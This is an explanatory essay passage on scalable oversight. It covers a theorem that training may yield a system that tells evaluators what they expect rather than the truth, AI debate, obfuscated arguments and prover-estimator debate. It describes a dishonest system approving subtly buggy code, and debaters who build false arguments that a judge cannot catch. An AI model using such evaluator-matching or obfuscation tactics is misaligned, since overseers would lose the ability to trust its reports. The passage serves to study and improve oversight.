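The main theorem covers an evaluator who is perfect during training but would make mistakes in some situation outside it. A system that judges computer code can illustrate the four steps of the argument.

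1. During training the programs are simple, and the evaluator labels every one correctly. The true answer and the evaluator's opinion always agree.
2. A system that aims to give true answers and a system that aims to match the evaluator therefore earn the same reward.
3. If the training method has no preference among systems that perform equally well, it may produce either one.
4. Later, someone submits a program with a bug too subtle for the evaluator. The honest system reports the bug, and the other system approves the program.

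The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that such a method may produce a dishonest system, but it doesn't give the probability that it will. It also applies only to training methods that are indifferent between equally capable systems. A method that favours simpler or faster reporters, or that inspects the network's internal numbers, is not indifferent, so the theorem does not rule out the penalties that Christiano and colleagues tried.

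Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables. Christiano, Cotra and Xu had considered the case where they don't. For example, people might blame influenza on bad air, or "miasma", while an AI system predicts the disease from viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the people might ask the system whether there was miasma. The honest answer is probably yes if the guests caught influenza, because there is a real cause behind what people call miasma, but no if somebody poisoned them. With less familiar concepts, it may be unclear what the honest answer would be.

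In a footnote, Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that one system might answer better than another because it has more computing power, but they set this aside and assume that every system makes optimal use of its model of the world. This is the assumption that matters most for uncomputed answers, and it again amounts to logical omniscience. Such a system would be certain of the factors of RSA-2048 and, if honest, would state them. The theorem therefore covers the problem of getting a model to report what it has computed, but not the problem of getting the computation done.

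### Rewarding a proof

A supervisor who can check a model's answer doesn't need to rely on the model's honesty or know what the model knows. In reinforcement learning on theorems, a developer can reward any proof that Lean's proof-checker accepts, whether the model remembered the proof or found it. The model earns no reward for imitating a person's opinion, because the checker rejects even a convincing argument if it has a gap.

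People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, as the misworded Erdős problems showed. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, since the statement and its definitions may fit on a few pages while the proof runs to millions of lines. Training also has to include theorems the model can sometimes prove, because it gets no reward if it never finds a proof.

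Some answers are easy to check in only one direction. If a reviewer claims that a program crashes on a particular input, someone can check by running it on that input. But no single run can confirm a claim that the program never crashes on any input. A formal proof could, but only after someone has written down exactly what the program should do. Often the question is whether the program does what its users want, which nobody can state in Lean.

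### Debate between models

Supervisors need another method for claims like these. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two copies of a model to argue against each other. The copies take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each copy can gain by exposing the other's errors.

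The person judging doesn't have to follow the whole subject. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes a single step, which calls a library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version of the library. The judge now only has to look up a version number.

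In principle, a debate can examine a very long computation in a few rounds. Suppose one debater claims that a million-step calculation ends in a certain result, and states the intermediate result at the halfway point. If the final result is wrong, at least one half contains an error. The opponent chooses a half with an error, the first debater states the result halfway through that part, and so on. After 20 rounds they have narrowed the dispute to one step, and the judge checks it.

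The opponent has to know which half to choose. She can work this out for a million-step calculation by repeating it, but an argument that a person could follow may be far longer than the computation that led the model to its answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this argument can be too long for the model to write out, even when the model's own computation is short. If the argument's length were the square of the number of steps in the computation, for example, a million steps would become a trillion. The original theory of debate avoided this difficulty by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power.

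### Flaws that neither side can find

Experiments with human debaters and judges ran into the difficulty. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes these experiments, many of which used physics problems. Dishonest debaters used a series of tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, when debaters exploited ambiguous wording, the researchers let opponents question a saved copy of the debater about what an earlier statement had meant.

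They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which reach a false conclusion through many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, without either debater being able to tell which. To construct one, a debater starts from the false answer and looks for a supporting claim that would be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. He then defends that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the answer rests on a large set of claims, and he doesn't know which are false.

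Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048. The honest debater shows that it is composite by running a primality test and giving a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but if she could reliably tell which in every round, she could factor RSA-2048. If she has to guess between two equally likely halves each time, her chance of guessing right in all of the first 20 rounds is about one in a million.

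The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about her proof, saying that one of its steps must be wrong although he can't find it. In both cases the judge sees a long argument in which every step he checks looks right, and a debater who insists it contains an error. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could handle this example by learning that factoring is much harder than finding a mistake in a short proof, but they saw no such clue in the physics arguments.

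Random checks help only with some arguments. If an argument has a thousand steps and a single wrong step ruins the conclusion, checking 22 steps at random finds that error about 2% of the time. If it takes at least a hundred wrong steps to ruin the conclusion, the same checks find one of them at least about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is robust in this way or small enough for the debaters to search in full.

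Checking the argument here requires new computation. The flaw is at a definite step, but nobody has worked out which one. Both debaters could be willing to report everything they have computed and still be unable to name it.

### Putting a probability on each step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, defends an answer, while the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

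1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how likely each possible answer is.
2. The prover breaks the argument into a few smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for those claims.
4. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. The prover breaks that claim into smaller ones, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until a person can judge the claim directly.

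The prover earns a reward if it predicts the direction of the estimator's errors correctly, and loses if it doesn't. In the middle rounds, the errors are inconsistencies between the probability of a claim and the probabilities of the smaller claims beneath it. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimator's.

Suppose the prover argues that RSA-2048 is prime by dividing the possible factors into four ranges and claiming that each range contains none. The estimator has run a primality test and knows that one claim is false. If the factor is equally likely to be in any of the ranges, the estimator gives each claim a 75% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that 75% is too low. If a person could judge that claim at once, the prover would gain 0.25 three times out of four and lose 0.75 the other time:

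0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

The prover gains nothing on average, because it doesn't know where the factor is either. That ignorance protected it in ordinary debate, but here it has to point to a particular mistake in the estimator's probabilities.

The researchers prove that for every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to about what it earns by answering correctly, without using vastly more computation. The extra computation grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), among other factors, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. That expression is 128 for two claims and about 10 billion for ten. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so nobody can run it. The proof also doesn't establish whether training would find such an estimator.

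### When an honest prover can win

An honest prover is sure of a reward only under two conditions. It must be able to answer every smaller claim that comes up, and its argument must be stable, which means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

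for some modest number ρ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of the published studies found effective. The claim that most studies support the drug has ρ = 4, so a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the claim. A proof with 100 necessary steps has ρ = 100. A 1% doubt about each step could mean that there is always exactly one wrong step, and then the proof always fails.

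An estimator can therefore defeat a correct but delicate argument by expressing a little doubt about every step. The method can't distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones, so the researchers accept that it may reject true answers whose only available arguments are unstable. They suggest that a future version could require Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use debate for the rest.

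Stability also affects how many debates training requires. Developers need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds, so with ρ = 4 and ten rounds they would need about a million. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a version dated July 2026 corrects the error.

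Better debate would not necessarily reveal what a predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that debate worked as its designers hoped, and still expected the human simulator to be possible. Debate ends in claims that people can judge, but a predictor might anticipate a theft from patterns that nobody can turn into such claims with a reasonable amount of computation.

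A debate about the fifty-year effects of a tax on sugary drinks would run into both problems. Its early rounds might go well, because many studies, none decisive alone, can support the claim that people buy fewer sugary drinks after such a tax. But the argument would also need claims about what people will drink and which diseases doctors will be able to treat decades from now. An honest prover has not computed those answers, and perhaps no amount of computation on today's data would supply them. The estimator could give these claims middling probabilities, and the prover could not show which probabilities were wrong. Developers could at least notice the failure, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the prover's average reward would in that case stay below a known threshold.
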